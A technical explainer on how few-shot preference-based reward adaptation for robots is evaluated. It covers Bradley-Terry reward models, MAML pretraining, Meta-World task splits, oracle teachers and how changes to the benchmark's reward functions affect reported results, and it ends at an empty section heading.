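# Evaluating few-shot reward adaptation with task splits and simulated teachers

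## What few-shot reward adaptation is and what its tests measure

Few-shot reward adaptation is a technique for teaching robots new tasks with little human effort. A network first learns to score robot behaviour on earlier tasks, using many judgements about which of two examples is better. It then adapts its scores to a new task using a few new judgements. Researchers test the technique mostly in simulation. They leave some tasks out of the first stage, then count how many judgements it takes before a robot can perform those tasks.

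The setting is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible. Here the program controls a robot, and its policy is the rule that picks an action in each state of the robot and its surroundings. For tasks such as opening a door, researchers usually grade a policy by its success rate, the share of trials in which the robot completes the task.

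Reward functions are difficult to write. If a robot arm is learning to open a door, a reward given only when the door is open leaves the untrained arm with almost nothing to learn from. A more gradual reward has to combine the door's angle, the arm's distance from the handle and any other relevant quantities into one number, and a policy can then score well on that number while behaving in ways nobody wanted. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) trained a simulated two-legged walker on its benchmark's own reward, and it reached the top score while walking on one leg.

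People can compare robot behaviours instead of writing a reward function. In each comparison, or query, a person sees two short pieces of behaviour and picks the better one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, fitted deep networks to such answers. Their contractors watched clips of one to two seconds, took three to five seconds per answer on average, and compared several hundred to several thousand pairs for each task. Robot manipulation has needed more comparisons. On Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated tasks for a robot arm, Lee and colleagues allowed between 2,500 and 50,000 per task, with a program answering in place of a person. At the contractors' pace, a person would need 42 to 69 hours to answer 50,000, and would have to start over for the next task.

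### From answers to a reward

The pieces of behaviour in a comparison are called segments. A segment is a run of states and actions with a fixed number of time steps. The reward model is a network $\hat r_\psi(s,a)$, with weights $\psi$, that gives a number to every state and action, and a segment's score is the sum over its steps:

$$R_\psi(A)=\sum_{t}\hat r_\psi(s_t^A,a_t^A)$$

The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, turns two such scores into the probability that a teacher prefers segment A to segment B:

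$$P_\psi(A\succ B)=\frac{\exp R_\psi(A)}{\exp R_\psi(A)+\exp R_\psi(B)}$$

Christiano and colleagues liken this to the Elo ratings of chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who wins. Training then looks for the weights that make the answers in a dataset $\mathcal D$ as probable as possible, by minimising the cross-entropy loss

$$\mathcal L(\psi,\mathcal D)=-\frac{1}{|\mathcal D|}\sum_{\mathcal D}\log P_\psi(\text{preferred}\succ\text{other})$$

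If a reward model gives the three steps of segment A the values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and those of segment B the values 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, the segments' scores are the sums, 1.5 and 0.5. The model then predicts that the teacher will prefer A with probability $e^{1.5}/(e^{1.5}+e^{0.5})$, about 0.73. The loss on this comparison is $-\log 0.73$, or 0.31, if the teacher chooses A, and 1.31 if the teacher chooses B. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap between the two scores has size 0.27 if the teacher chooses A and 0.73 if the teacher chooses B, so the gradient on the weights is 2.7 times as large here when the answer contradicts the model. A mistaken answer can therefore make the model much worse when there are few answers to learn from.

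The formula depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding the same constant to every step's reward doesn't change the probability. Each of the teacher's answers compares two whole segments, so the network has to learn from many answers which steps deserved the credit. This is a large part of why deep reward models have used so many comparisons. Christiano and colleagues count a tie as half a vote for each segment, whereas *PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same probability but leaves ties out of the loss.

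### Pretraining a reward model on other tasks

Much work on reducing the number of comparisons needed to learn a reward has focused on choosing better questions about one task. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Hejna and Sadigh (2022) instead used comparisons from other tasks, and they report needing 20 times fewer comparisons on Meta-World. They reason that tasks overlap, so data on opening windows and drawers should help a reward model for opening doors. The method assumes that all tasks have the same states and actions but differ in their rewards and sometimes in their physics.

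Each training task $i$ has a dataset $\mathcal D_i$ of labelled comparisons. In the experiments, the simulator supplies a reward for every training task, so a program, rather than a person, can add up the reward over each segment and mark the better one. Where no such reward exists, Hejna and Sadigh suggest other sources of labels, such as treating the behaviour of a policy already trained for task $i$ as better than that of policies trained for other tasks.

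Pretraining uses an existing algorithm, Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML), which looks for weights that are a good place to start from. It has an inner and an outer update. The inner update takes a trial step on one task's comparisons:

$$\psi_i=\psi-\alpha\nabla_\psi\mathcal L(\psi,\mathcal D_i)$$

The outer update changes the starting weights so that the loss falls when measured after the trial steps:

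$$\psi\leftarrow\psi-\beta\nabla_\psi\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal L(\psi_i,\mathcal D_i)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the sizes of the two steps and $N$ is the number of training tasks. In practice, each outer update draws four tasks and uses 32 comparisons per task for the trial step and 32 to score the result.

MAML differs from pooling all the comparisons and fitting one model to them. Suppose a model has a single weight $w$, its loss is $\tfrac12 w^2$ on one task and $\tfrac92(w-1)^2$ on another, and the step size $\alpha$ is 0.1. Pooled training settles at $w=0.9$, close to the second task's optimum of 1, because that task's loss is steeper. MAML settles at $w=0.1$. From there, one step on the second task covers nine tenths of the distance to its optimum. One step on the first task covers only a tenth of the distance, but $w$ is already close to that task's optimum of 0. After one step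 on each task, the summed loss is about 0.04, against 0.33 from the pooled starting point. The weights that MAML finds need not be good for any task before adaptation.

### Adapting to the new task

The robot learns the new task by alternating between practice and questions. In Hejna and Sadigh's test on Meta-World's window-closing task, the robot practised in simulation, pausing every 5,000 time steps for eight comparisons, up to a total of 200 comparisons. The segments being compared each lasted 25 time steps.

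The method picks comparisons at random in the first session and by disagreement in later ones. To measure disagreement, it computes the Bradley-Terry probability under each of three reward models in an ensemble, then picks the pairs whose three probabilities have the largest standard deviation. A pair rated 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 is therefore picked before one rated 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. Picking by disagreement clearly helped compared with random choice on opening a drawer but made no difference on some other tasks, and Christiano and colleagues had earlier found tasks on which it hurt performance.

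After each session, the method discards the adapted weights, returns to the pretrained ones, and adapts again on all the answers collected so far. It resets because the segments change as the robot improves. Early segments may show an arm wandering about and later ones a half-shut window, and weights tuned to the early answers are a poor starting point for the whole set. Hejna and Sadigh tested this with a variant that starts from the pretrained weights once and then continues training without resetting. This variant generally did better than a reward model without pretraining, but worse than the full method.

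Few-shot adaptation can take many steps, although the formula above prepares the weights for only one. After each session, the method takes up to 40 steps, stopping early if the reward model agrees with 95% of the answers. If agreement is still below 95% after 40 steps, ordinary training takes over.

Between sessions, the policy learns from the current reward model using Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses the robot's stored experience and favours some randomness in its actions so that it keeps exploring. Each time SAC draws stored steps for an update, the latest reward model assigns their rewards, so a new batch of answers also changes the rewards for old experience. Only the reward model's weights carry over from pretraining, so the policy still has to learn by trial and error how to close the window. The method is claimed to reduce only the number of answers needed, not the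 amount of practice. At eight answers every 5,000 steps, the robot has practised for 125,000 steps by the time the 200th answer comes in.

### Inferring the task instead

Some methods with the same aim never retrain a reward model on the new task. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation*, and Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Adaptation from Human Feedback via Preference-Order-Preserving Task Embedding*, train a single policy on many tasks and give it both the state and a short vector that describes the task. On a new task, comparisons are used only to find the right vector, and the policy can then act without further training. This can take very few comparisons. Ten error-free answers, each a choice between two options, can distinguish at most $2^{10}$, or 1,024, candidate descriptions, which may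 well be enough if tasks differ in the direction or speed of running. However, the policy must already be able to perform the task described. Adapting a reward model is less limited, because a new policy trained on it can learn a movement that no earlier task required, provided the adapted model rewards the right behavior.

Both approaches are called "few-shot", but the number of comparisons they use on a new task varies widely. Ren and colleagues allow 10. Hejna and Sadigh used between 36 and 100 when a person answered, and between 200 and 2,500 when a simulated teacher answered on Meta-World. The 2,500 is as large as the smallest Meta-World budget that Lee and colleagues gave to a reward model that had not been trained on earlier tasks. Wang and colleagues, whose own method asks no questions about the new task, call Hejna and Sadigh's approach data-intensive at both stages. That description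 is fair for the runs with a simulated teacher but rather harsh for those with a person. We can tell little from the budgets about which method is better without knowing how much the new task differs from the old ones.

### The choices an evaluator has to make

Nearly all of these tests measure how well a policy performs after the teacher has given a set number of answers. They seldom score the reward model directly. A success rate therefore reflects the combined effect of the pretraining, the questions, the teacher and the policy's luck in exploring, and its meaning depends on how the evaluator set up the test.

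A test task may repeat a training task with the window in a different place, or it may involve a different object and a different movement. Success on the first kind of task is weak evidence of success on the second. The comparisons are usually answered by an oracle teacher, a program that always prefers the segment with the higher total ground-truth reward, which is computed by the hand-written reward function that comes with the simulated task. Unlike people, an oracle teacher makes no mistakes, so the evaluator has to decide whether to add errors to its answers and by what rule.

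The reported reduction in teacher answers is a ratio that changes with the baseline's budget, how skipped questions are treated, and whether the labels used in pretraining are counted. If real people take part, their experience also matters. The main subject in Hejna and Sadigh already knew both the benchmarks and this kind of learning. A control run with the same budget and no pretraining can show that pretraining helped, but not why. The reward model may have learned something general about handling objects, or its training tasks may have included a reward so close to the new one that a few answers were enough to select it. Both cases could produce the same reduction in answers.

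## Choosing the training and test tasks

An evaluator first has to decide which tasks to use for pretraining and which to hold back for testing. The test tasks can differ from the training tasks in two ways. In parametric variation, only numerical values change, such as the position of a goal or the speed at which the robot should run. In non-parametric variation, the kind of task changes. *Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of reaching for a puck. Moving the puck creates a new task that differs from the old one only in the puck's coordinates, but coordinates can't describe the difference between reaching for a puck and opening a window.

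Yu and colleagues argue that there is little reason to expect a robot trained on a single kind of task to learn another kind quickly. For example, a robot that has practised with many puck positions but has never encountered a door is unlikely to learn to open one quickly.

The two kinds of variation are not sharply separated. Meta-World counts opening and closing a drawer as different kinds of task, although in both the robot slides the same handle along the same track and only the end point differs. Yu and colleagues also point out that closing a drawer and pushing a block can look nearly identical for some positions of the objects. They welcome this overlap because without it a network might memorise each task separately.

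### Meta-World and its splits

Meta-World contains 50 tabletop tasks for one simulated Sawyer robot arm. The tasks involve everyday objects such as doors, drawers, windows, taps and a coffee machine, and each requires some combination of reaching, pushing and grasping. A door turns on a hinge and a drawer slides, so the same pull on a handle has different effects.

All 50 tasks use the same format for actions and observations. An action is four numbers between −1 and 1. Three move the gripper through space, and the fourth sets the force of its fingers. An observation is 39 numbers. Eighteen describe the present moment: three for the gripper's position, one for how far it is open, and seven each for the position and orientation of up to two objects. Another 18 give the same measurements from the previous time step, and the last three give the position of the goal. If a task has only one object,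 the values for the second are zero.

Because of this common layout, a single reward model can take the 43 numbers of any task's state and action as input. However, the same entry can mean different things in different tasks. The fifth to seventh entries give the position of the first object, which may be a door handle in one task and a puck in another, and the observation doesn't include the object's identity.

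Yu and colleagues vary the positions of objects or goals within nearly every kind of task. If doors always stood in one place and drawers in another, a network could identify the task from the object's location and output the memorised reward. Varying the positions makes memorising harder but doesn't rule it out. For example, a network could still distinguish some tasks by whether the entries for the second object are zeros.

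Yu and colleagues define three splits for testing how well learning carries over to held-out tasks.

| Split | Training tasks | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| ML1 | One kind of task, with 50 random sets of object and goal positions | The same kind of task, with 50 other sets of positions |
| ML10 | Reach, push, pick and place, open door, close drawer, press button from above, insert peg from the side, open window, sweep, basketball | Open drawer, close door, place on shelf, sweep into hole, pull lever |
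| ML45 | All 45 remaining kinds | Pick from bin, close box, insert hand, lock door, unlock door |

ML1 tests only parametric variation, and Yu and colleagues ran it on reaching, pushing, and picking and placing. ML10 and ML45 test both parametric variation and variation between kinds of task, since the positions also change within each kind. For these two benchmarks, Yu and colleagues deliberately chose training tasks that share some structure with the test tasks.

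ML45 uses all 50 tasks, and its training set includes the five that ML10 holds out, such as opening a drawer. Those five are therefore not new tasks for a reward model pretrained on ML45. ML10 can also be confused with MT10, a Meta-World set for training one policy on ten tasks and testing it on the same ten. MT10 includes opening a drawer, so pretraining on it also trains the model on one of ML10's test tasks.

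To see how hard the splits are, Yu and colleagues ran methods that adapt a policy using the true reward, without any comparisons. RL², in which a network with memory adapts to the history of its own actions and rewards, did best on ML10's test tasks. It succeeded in 35.8% of trials there, compared with 86.9% on the training tasks. MAML, applied here to a policy instead of a reward model, reached 31.6% on the test tasks. On ML45's test tasks, MAML rose to 39.9% and RL² fell to 33.3%.

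These figures don't show whether more kinds of training task help, because ML10 and ML45 have different test tasks. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025), a revised release of the benchmark, added an intermediate split with 25 training tasks. In its experiments, MAML performed about equally well with all three sizes of training set.

### The split that Hejna and Sadigh used

Hejna and Sadigh modified version 2 of ML10 to compare their method directly with that of Lee and colleagues on the hardest tasks in the earlier tests, which Hejna and Sadigh list as Sweep Into, Drawer Open and Button Press. Their test set has six tasks.

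| Test task | What the robot has to do | Standard split that holds it out | Comparisons allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window Close | Push a window shut | Neither | 200 |
| Door Close | Shut a door that turns on a joint | ML10 | 200 |
| Door Unlock | Turn a lock counter-clockwise | ML45 | 500 |
| Button Press | Press a button | Neither | 500 |
| Drawer Open | Pull a drawer open | ML10 | 1,000 |
| Sweep Into | Sweep a puck into a hole | ML10 | 2,500 |

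Three of these six tasks come from ML10's test set, but the other two ML10 test tasks, placing an object on a shelf and pulling a lever, are left out. A result on the six tasks is therefore not an ML10 result.

The ten training tasks are harder to establish. Hejna and Sadigh show them in a figure but do not name them in the text or on their project page. A possible list comes from a student project by Kapnadak, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), *Comparison of Various Meta-Learning Paradigms in Few-Shot Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They generated their data with Hejna and Sadigh's code and used the ten standard ML10 training tasks. However, they tested on four of ML10's test tasks, including the shelf and the lever, so they may have followed the standard split rather than Hejna and Sadigh's.

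Hejna and Sadigh most likely used ML10's standard ten training tasks, though this is unconfirmed. None of their six test tasks is among those ten, so they could have changed the test set without changing the training set. The exact list matters because swapping a single training task could add or remove one that closely resembles a test task.

Papers also count training tasks differently. Hejna and Sadigh describe their reward models as pretrained on only ten earlier tasks, but they used 25 parametric variations of each, which makes 250 different reward functions. Yu and colleagues count such variations as separate tasks when they describe MT10 as having 500 training tasks. "Ten training tasks" therefore refers to the number of kinds of task used in pretraining, not to how densely the positions within each kind were covered.

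Hejna and Sadigh tested on the standalone versions of the six tasks, as Lee and colleagues did. These versions include some object positions that the pretraining data did not cover, so the test combines a new kind of task with some new positions. Hejna and Sadigh say this makes the test slightly harder.

Their method achieved success rates close to 100% on almost all six tasks. On every task except Button Press, it matched a policy trained on the true reward. This comparison matters when choosing test tasks, because failure on a task is little evidence about the reward model if ordinary reinforcement learning would have failed too. Yu and colleagues found that SAC could learn each of the benchmark's 50 tasks to some degree when trained on it alone.

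A success rate near 100% isn't comparable to the 35.8% that RL² reached on ML10, because the policies had very different amounts of practice on the new task. Methods such as RL² have to change their behaviour after very little practice. McLean and colleagues allowed ten episodes, or 5,000 time steps at the 500 steps per episode that Yu and colleagues used. Hejna and Sadigh's newly trained policy had practised for 625,000 steps on Sweep Into by the time the last answer came in. Their result shows that an adapted reward model can be good enough to train a policy on, but it doesn't show that a policy can learn a new task after so little practice.

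Six test tasks is also a small sample. Hejna and Sadigh ran each method with five random seeds, which shows how much the results vary between training runs, but not how much they would vary with other tasks. If the six tasks were a random sample of new kinds of task, matching the reference policy on five of them would give a 95% confidence interval for the true rate of about 36% to over 99%. The real uncertainty is larger because the tasks weren't chosen at random. The standard splits have only five test tasks, so going from complete failure to complete success on one of them raises the average by 20 percentage points.

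Hejna and Sadigh set each budget in the table at a twentieth of the largest that Lee and colleagues had used for the same task. The differences between tasks therefore reflect what a reward model needs without pretraining, rather than how unfamiliar each task was, even though Sweep Into's budget is more than ten times Window Close's.

Some tasks need many comparisons for reasons that have little to do with the training set. Hejna and Sadigh point out that certain Meta-World tasks are sequential. A teacher cannot usefully compare where two blocks end up until the robot has learned to grasp a block, so earlier questions about the final position are wasted.

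### Tasks that differ only in a goal or a speed

Many tests of adaptation use a much narrower range of tasks. Yu and colleagues complained that most earlier work on adapting policies varied only one or two numbers, such as the direction a simulated robot runs. Hejna and Sadigh ran several such tests alongside their Meta-World experiments.

| Test | What changes | Training tasks | Test tasks | Comparisons allowed |
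|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Velocity | Target speed | 10 speeds | 1 speed | 250, 500 or 1,000, from a simulated teacher |
| Point mass | Goal position | 16 goals | 1 goal | 36, from a person |
| Reacher | Goal position | 12 goals | 1 goal | 48, from a person |
| Panda reaching | Goal position | 75 goals | 2 goals | 200, from a simulated teacher |
| Panda block pushing | Goal position | 16 goals | 2 goals | 2,000, from a simulated teacher |

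In Cheetah Velocity, a simulated running robot has to hold a given speed. The training speeds run from 0.25 to 2.75 metres per second in steps of 0.25, leaving out 1.5, which is the test speed. The reward at each time step is

$$r=-|v-v^*|-\lVert a\rVert^2$$

where $v$ is the robot's speed, $v^*$ is the target and the last term penalises large actions. Only $v^*$ changes from one task to the next.

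These tasks are close to each other. If we ignore the penalty on actions and compare two segments in which the robot runs at steady speeds, the oracle teacher prefers the speed nearer the target. It therefore picks the faster segment if the average of the two speeds is below $v^*$, and the slower one if the average is above. Oracle teachers with targets of 1.25 and 1.5 metres per second disagree only when the average falls between those targets. For example, given speeds of 1.0 and 1.6, the first teacher prefers 1.0 and the second prefers 1.6. If the averages were spread evenly between 0 and 3, the two teachers would agree on about 92% of comparisons, so a reward model that had learned the 1.25 task would already predict most of the preferences on the test task correctly.

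Each answer also shows whether the target is above or below the average of the two speeds. With ideal questions, ten answers would narrow a range of 2.5 metres per second to less than 3 millimetres per second. Hejna and Sadigh's method took about 100 comparisons to settle, whichever question schedule they used. It has to adjust a whole network instead of a single number, and its questions can only cover behaviour the robot has already produced. Lee and colleagues' method still performed far worse with 1,000 comparisons.

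The variant that starts from the pretrained weights but never resets them also did well on Cheetah Velocity. It performed similarly to the full method, though slightly worse under two of the three schedules. On Meta-World, it did clearly worse than the full method. One plausible explanation is that pretraining on neighbouring speeds leaves so little to learn that the details of adaptation hardly matter. The new part of a method may therefore contribute little to good results on Cheetah Velocity.

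Hejna and Sadigh included the task because success at holding a speed depends on behaviour over time, whereas success in Meta-World depends on where an object ends up. The speed family thus tests a form of reward that Meta-World lacks, but its tasks are very similar to one another. It also has only ten training speeds, and Hejna and Sadigh note that earlier work on the same environment used more than 100.

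The point mass and reacher tasks come from the DM Control benchmark. In point mass, a dot moves around a square, and in reacher, a jointed arm moves its tip to a target. Hejna and Sadigh changed the reward in both to the negative distance from an unknown goal. The benchmark's own point mass reward is zero over much of the space, so an oracle teacher would often have had to compare two equal reward totals.

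For the point mass, the 16 training goals come from a grid with coordinates of 0, ±0.5 and ±1. The test goal, at (−0.75, 0.8), lies between grid points. The reacher's 12 training goals lie on three circles, with radii of 0.33, 0.66 and 1. Hejna and Sadigh give the test goal as (5.5, 0.8). If these are an angle in radians and a radius, as their description of the training goals suggests, the angle is 315 degrees. One training goal has the same angle and a radius of 0.66, so the "unseen" goal would be a short distance further out in a direction the pretraining data already covered.

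A variant of the point mass task adds a barrier across the middle of a larger square. The reward leads the dot first to a crossing point and then to the goal, and only the goal changes between tasks. After 200 comparisons, Hejna and Sadigh's method nearly matched a policy trained on the true reward. However, the hard part of this task is finding a way past the barrier, and the reward for that part is the same in pretraining and in the test.

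Hejna and Sadigh's tests on a physical robot, a Franka Panda arm, also used only new goals for a familiar task. They trained the policies in simulation, then transferred them to the arm. In reaching, the arm stopped on average 6.1 and 5.6 centimetres from the two test goals, compared with 10.5 and 12.9 for Lee and colleagues' method. In block pushing, the block ended on average 18.8 and 5.6 centimetres away, compared with 28.0 and 17.3. Pretraining helped in all four cases, but the average distances still exceeded Hejna and Sadigh's own thresholds for success, which were 2.5 centimetres for reaching and 5 for pushing. Some of that error may come from the transfer out of simulation. These results support the claim that the method can work on hardware, but they provide no evidence about new kinds of task there.

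A narrow range of tasks can still need many comparisons. Block pushing used 2,000, twice as many as Drawer Open, even though only the block's destination changed. The number of comparisons depends on how hard the movement is to learn as well as how far the new task is from the old ones, so an evaluator cannot judge that distance from the number alone.

The difference between a new goal and a new kind of task matters especially for methods that infer a description of the task. Xu and Zhu's framework, POEM, has an encoder that maps each task to a point in an embedding space, meant to preserve the order of preferences, and a decoder that turns a point into a policy. Because that policy must already be able to perform the task described, good results on tasks that differ in speed or direction are weak evidence that the method will do well on ML10.

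### Settings that change the difficulty

Tasks with the same name can differ in difficulty between studies. One important setting is whether the observation includes the goal. Suppose a robot moves along a line and its reward is $-|x-g|$, where $x$ is its position and $g$ the goal. If one training task has its goal at 1 and another at 3, a step to the right from position 2 is bad in the first task and good in the second.

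Parametric variation, such as moving the goal, tests adaptation only when the observation omits the goal. The reward model then receives the same input in two tasks with different goals and can't be right about both, so it has to learn from the teacher's new answers which way the new goal lies. If the observation includes the goal, one function fits every task, and a well-trained reward model may need no answers for a new position.

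Yu and colleagues hide the goal from the policy in ML1, and Hejna and Sadigh do the same in their altered ML10. McLean and colleagues describe this convention for all of Meta-World's tests of adaptation, with the three inputs reserved for the goal set to zero. In multi-task sets such as MT10, however, the policy receives the goal as input. An evaluator who collects pretraining data from MT10 and then tests on ML10 would therefore change the meaning of those three inputs between stages, unless they also set them to zero in the MT10 data.

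Hiding the goal also matters more in some tasks than in others. In Yu and colleagues' descriptions, the pushing task varies the positions of both the puck and the goal, so the puck's position gives no reliable clue to where it should go. In the descriptions of Hejna and Sadigh's six test tasks, only the position of the object (the window, door, button, drawer or puck) varies, so what the robot can already see probably largely determines the correct end point. Their test set may therefore depend less on finding a hidden goal than one that included pushing or reaching.

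The benchmark version is another such setting. McLean and colleagues report that Meta-World went through many undocumented changes after its release, including a new set of reward functions that replaced the originals. Changing the reward functions can alter the oracle teacher's answers as well as the policy's training. After these changes, researchers compared new results with published ones from a different version.

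For example, the original paper on PCGrad, a method for training a single policy on many tasks, reported 90% success on MT10, but McLean and colleagues obtained 70.5% with their own implementation. They suspect the original result came from a version of Meta-World that is no longer available. A gap of nearly 20 percentage points could reverse a ranking of methods.

McLean and colleagues recommend that researchers state which version they used and run the baselines themselves instead of copying published numbers. Hejna and Sadigh ran Lee and colleagues' method in their own set-up, so a change of version is unlikely to explain the advantage they report. A version difference is more likely to distort the comparison in a later study that takes its baseline figures from their graphs.

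Meta-World+ also lets researchers build custom splits by listing the training and test tasks by name. McLean and colleagues suggest using this to choose tasks with known similarities and study what carries over between them. However, the label on a custom split is less informative, because a set with ten training tasks may be much easier or harder than ML10, depending on the tasks chosen.

Even a task set with a fixed name reflects such choices. McLean and colleagues built the new 25-task training set from 12 tasks that a policy trained on all 50 had solved and 13 that it hadn't. This balances the set by how difficult the tasks are for a policy, but not by how much their rewards have in common with those of the test tasks, which matters most for a pretrained reward model.

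## Labelling comparisons with the task's own reward

In most experiments, an oracle teacher answers the comparisons once the tasks are chosen. Christiano and colleagues called it a synthetic oracle, and later papers often call it a scripted teacher.

Given two segments of equal length from the robot's recorded behaviour, it adds up the ground-truth reward over each and prefers the larger sum:

$$A\succ B\quad\text{if}\quad\sum_t r(s_t^A,a_t^A)>\sum_t r(s_t^B,a_t^B)$$

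Here $r$ is the ground-truth reward, not the learned reward $\hat r_\psi$. Christiano and colleagues' oracle can also label a pair as a tie, which was fairly common in Atari games because many short clips earn no reward. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for learning from comparisons, gives a rule that resolves exact ties in favour of the second segment.

Yu and colleagues' reward for opening a drawer adds two parts at each time step, each worth up to 5. One measures how close the drawer is to its open position, and the other measures how close the gripper is to the handle. Suppose that in segment A the gripper moves toward the handle of a shut drawer. In segment B the drawer is half open, but the gripper has slipped off the handle and is moving away. The values below are invented and cover three steps, while a real Meta-World segment has 25.

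| Time step | A: gripper | A: drawer | A: reward | B: gripper | B: drawer | B: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Sum | | | 15.0 | | | 9.0 |

The oracle teacher prefers A, although the drawer is further open in B. If the drawer in B were fully open, the drawer's part of the reward would be 5 at every step, B's sum would rise to 18, and the oracle would prefer B.

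The answer records only which sum is larger, so it would be the same if the sums were 9.01 and 9. The oracle also gives the same answer every time, whereas under the Bradley-Terry model, with scores of 15 and 9, a teacher would choose B about once in 400 comparisons. Because the oracle's answers are always consistent, a reward model can keep lowering its loss by widening gaps between segments it already ranks correctly. For example, doubling a gap from 1 to 2 lowers the loss from 0.31 to 0.13. Hejna and Sadigh limit the network's output to between −1 and 1 per time step, so the score of a 25-step segment stays between −25 and 25.

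### Labels for pretraining and for adaptation

Hejna and Sadigh use the oracle teacher in both pretraining and adaptation. It uses each training task's own reward to label the pretraining comparisons, then the test task's reward to answer questions during adaptation. The policy never receives the test task's reward directly.

The same reward also trains the SAC policy used as the reference for good performance. For Meta-World, however, Yu and colleagues defined success separately from the reward, because the size of the reward doesn't directly show how successful a policy is. Success typically means that the object ends up within a small distance of its goal, such as 5 centimetres. A high success rate therefore shows that the oracle's answers led to a finished task as well as to a high reward. The point mass and reacher tests lack this check, because the ground-truth reward both determines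 the oracle's answers and measures performance.

Pretraining needs both behaviour to compare and a reward to compare it by. Hejna and Sadigh recorded 52 episodes for each of their 250 Meta-World training variations, using actions from four sources.

| Source of the actions | Episodes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The scripted expert for this variation | 15 | 29% |
| Experts for other variations of the same kind of task | 25 | 48% |
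| Experts for other kinds of task | 10 | 19% |
| Random actions | 2 | 4% |

The scripted experts are hand-written policies that come with the benchmark. Hejna and Sadigh added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the experts' actions, which range from −1 to 1.

This mixture gives the reward model many examples of competent movement towards the wrong place. If every episode has the same length and the segments come from them at random, both segments show the right expert in only 8% of pairs, exactly one does in 41%, and neither does in 51%. Much of the pretraining data therefore compares two attempts at something else, and a robot also produces such attempts early in its practice on a new task.

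Hejna and Sadigh drew 6,000 random comparisons from each variation's episodes and labelled them with the ground-truth reward. The 250 variations give 1.5 million labels, none of which count towards the query budget. These labels are not all independent, because many segments share time steps. If each episode lasts 500 time steps, a variation has 26,000 recorded steps and its 12,000 segments contain 300,000 steps in total, so each recorded step appears in about 11 or 12 segments on average.

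The other experiments used different recipes.

| Experiment | Source of the behaviour | Comparisons per training task | Labels in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Velocity | Stored practice of policies trained on the true reward | 40,000 | 400,000 |
| Point mass | Random actions | 4,000 | 64,000 |
| Reacher | Random actions | 4,000 | 48,000 |
| Panda reaching | Random actions | 6,000 | 450,000 |
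| Panda block pushing | Mostly policies trained to push to each goal, with some random episodes | 20,000 | 320,000 |

Random actions are enough when the task is to move a dot or an arm to a point, since they pass near many goals, but they would rarely open a drawer. For the harder tasks, the recipe requires an existing reward function for every earlier task and a policy that can perform it. This is realistic for a simulated benchmark that supplies both, but much less so for a household robot whose earlier tasks people taught by hand.

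If the numerical rewards are available, turning them into comparisons loses information. Hejna and Sadigh note that a network could instead learn to predict the rewards directly. They chose comparisons to match the adaptation stage and because comparisons can come from more sources. They also say that they did not tune the data generation for the Panda arm, "unlike in Meta-World". Anyone repeating the test should check which tasks guided the Meta-World tuning, because tuning data generation on the test tasks would make those tasks less new.

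### Meta-World's two sets of reward functions

The oracle teacher depends entirely on the reward function behind it, and Meta-World has had two sets of reward functions. According to McLean and colleagues, the benchmark's designers made version 1 by writing one pick-and-place function, then removing steps to suit other tasks. The full function led the gripper through a fixed sequence of moving above the object and opening, going down, closing, rising high enough to clear any wall, moving above the goal and coming down again. For reaching, only the move to the goal remained. On some tasks, a policy could optimise the version 1 reward without achieving a high success rate.

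Version 1 also recorded whether the gripper had already closed, so the reward at one time step could depend on earlier steps. A reward model that receives only the current state and action can't reproduce such a reward exactly. Version 2 was designed to remove this dependence.

Version 2 has 50 mostly separate functions built from conditions, such as the gripper being near the handle. Each condition equals 1 when it is met and falls towards 0 as the robot or object gets further from meeting it. Some functions add the conditions together with weights. Others combine two conditions $a$ and $b$ with the Hamacher product, $ab/(a+b-ab)$, which is low if either is low. For values of 0.9 and 0.1, the product is about 0.1, whereas the average is 0.5. The final reward ranges from 0 to 10, with 10 for a solved task. Because the functions share these parts, the rewards of different tasks resemble one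 another, which may itself help a pretrained model.

The designers added conditions to a reward function until PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, could learn the task from it. PPO reached a success rate of roughly 90% on at least 45 of the 50 tasks within 20 million time steps. The functions therefore work well for training policies, but they may not rank short segments as a person would.

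For picking and placing, the version 1 reward starts slightly below zero and reaches about 1,200 per time step on success. The difference in scale alone wouldn't affect the oracle teacher, because multiplying every reward by 120 leaves the larger sum larger. But a difference in how the reward grows with progress can reverse the teacher's labels. Suppose segment A has 24 steps of little progress and one step with the task solved, while segment B has 25 steps with the task half done. If version 1 gives 0 for little progress and 20 for half done, the teacher prefers A by 1,200 to 500. If version 2 gives 1 and 4, with 10 for success, the teacher prefers B by 100 to 34. The intermediate values are invented, but they show why a label from one version may not hold under the other.

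McLean and colleagues ran the same methods with both versions. The table shows success rates on MT10 for three methods that train a single policy on all ten tasks.

| Method | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.4% | 84.9% |
| PaCo | 26.2% | 73.6% |
| MOORE | 61.4% | 83.2% |

The 2024 paper that introduced MOORE reported 88.7% for MOORE and 71.8% for Soft Modularization. According to McLean and colleagues, the MOORE figure came from version 2 rewards and the Soft Modularization figure from version 1. When both methods use version 2, Soft Modularization scores slightly higher.

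The effect also varies between methods that adapt to new tasks. MAML did about equally well with either version, while RL² did much worse with version 1, probably because it takes the raw reward as an input. All these methods learn from the reward itself, so the results don't show how much the version changes the number of comparisons a reward model needs. The reference policy can also change with the version, since SAC learns from the reward too. An evaluator therefore has to use the same version for the pretraining labels, the answers on the test task and the reference policy.

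### What an oracle teacher makes possible

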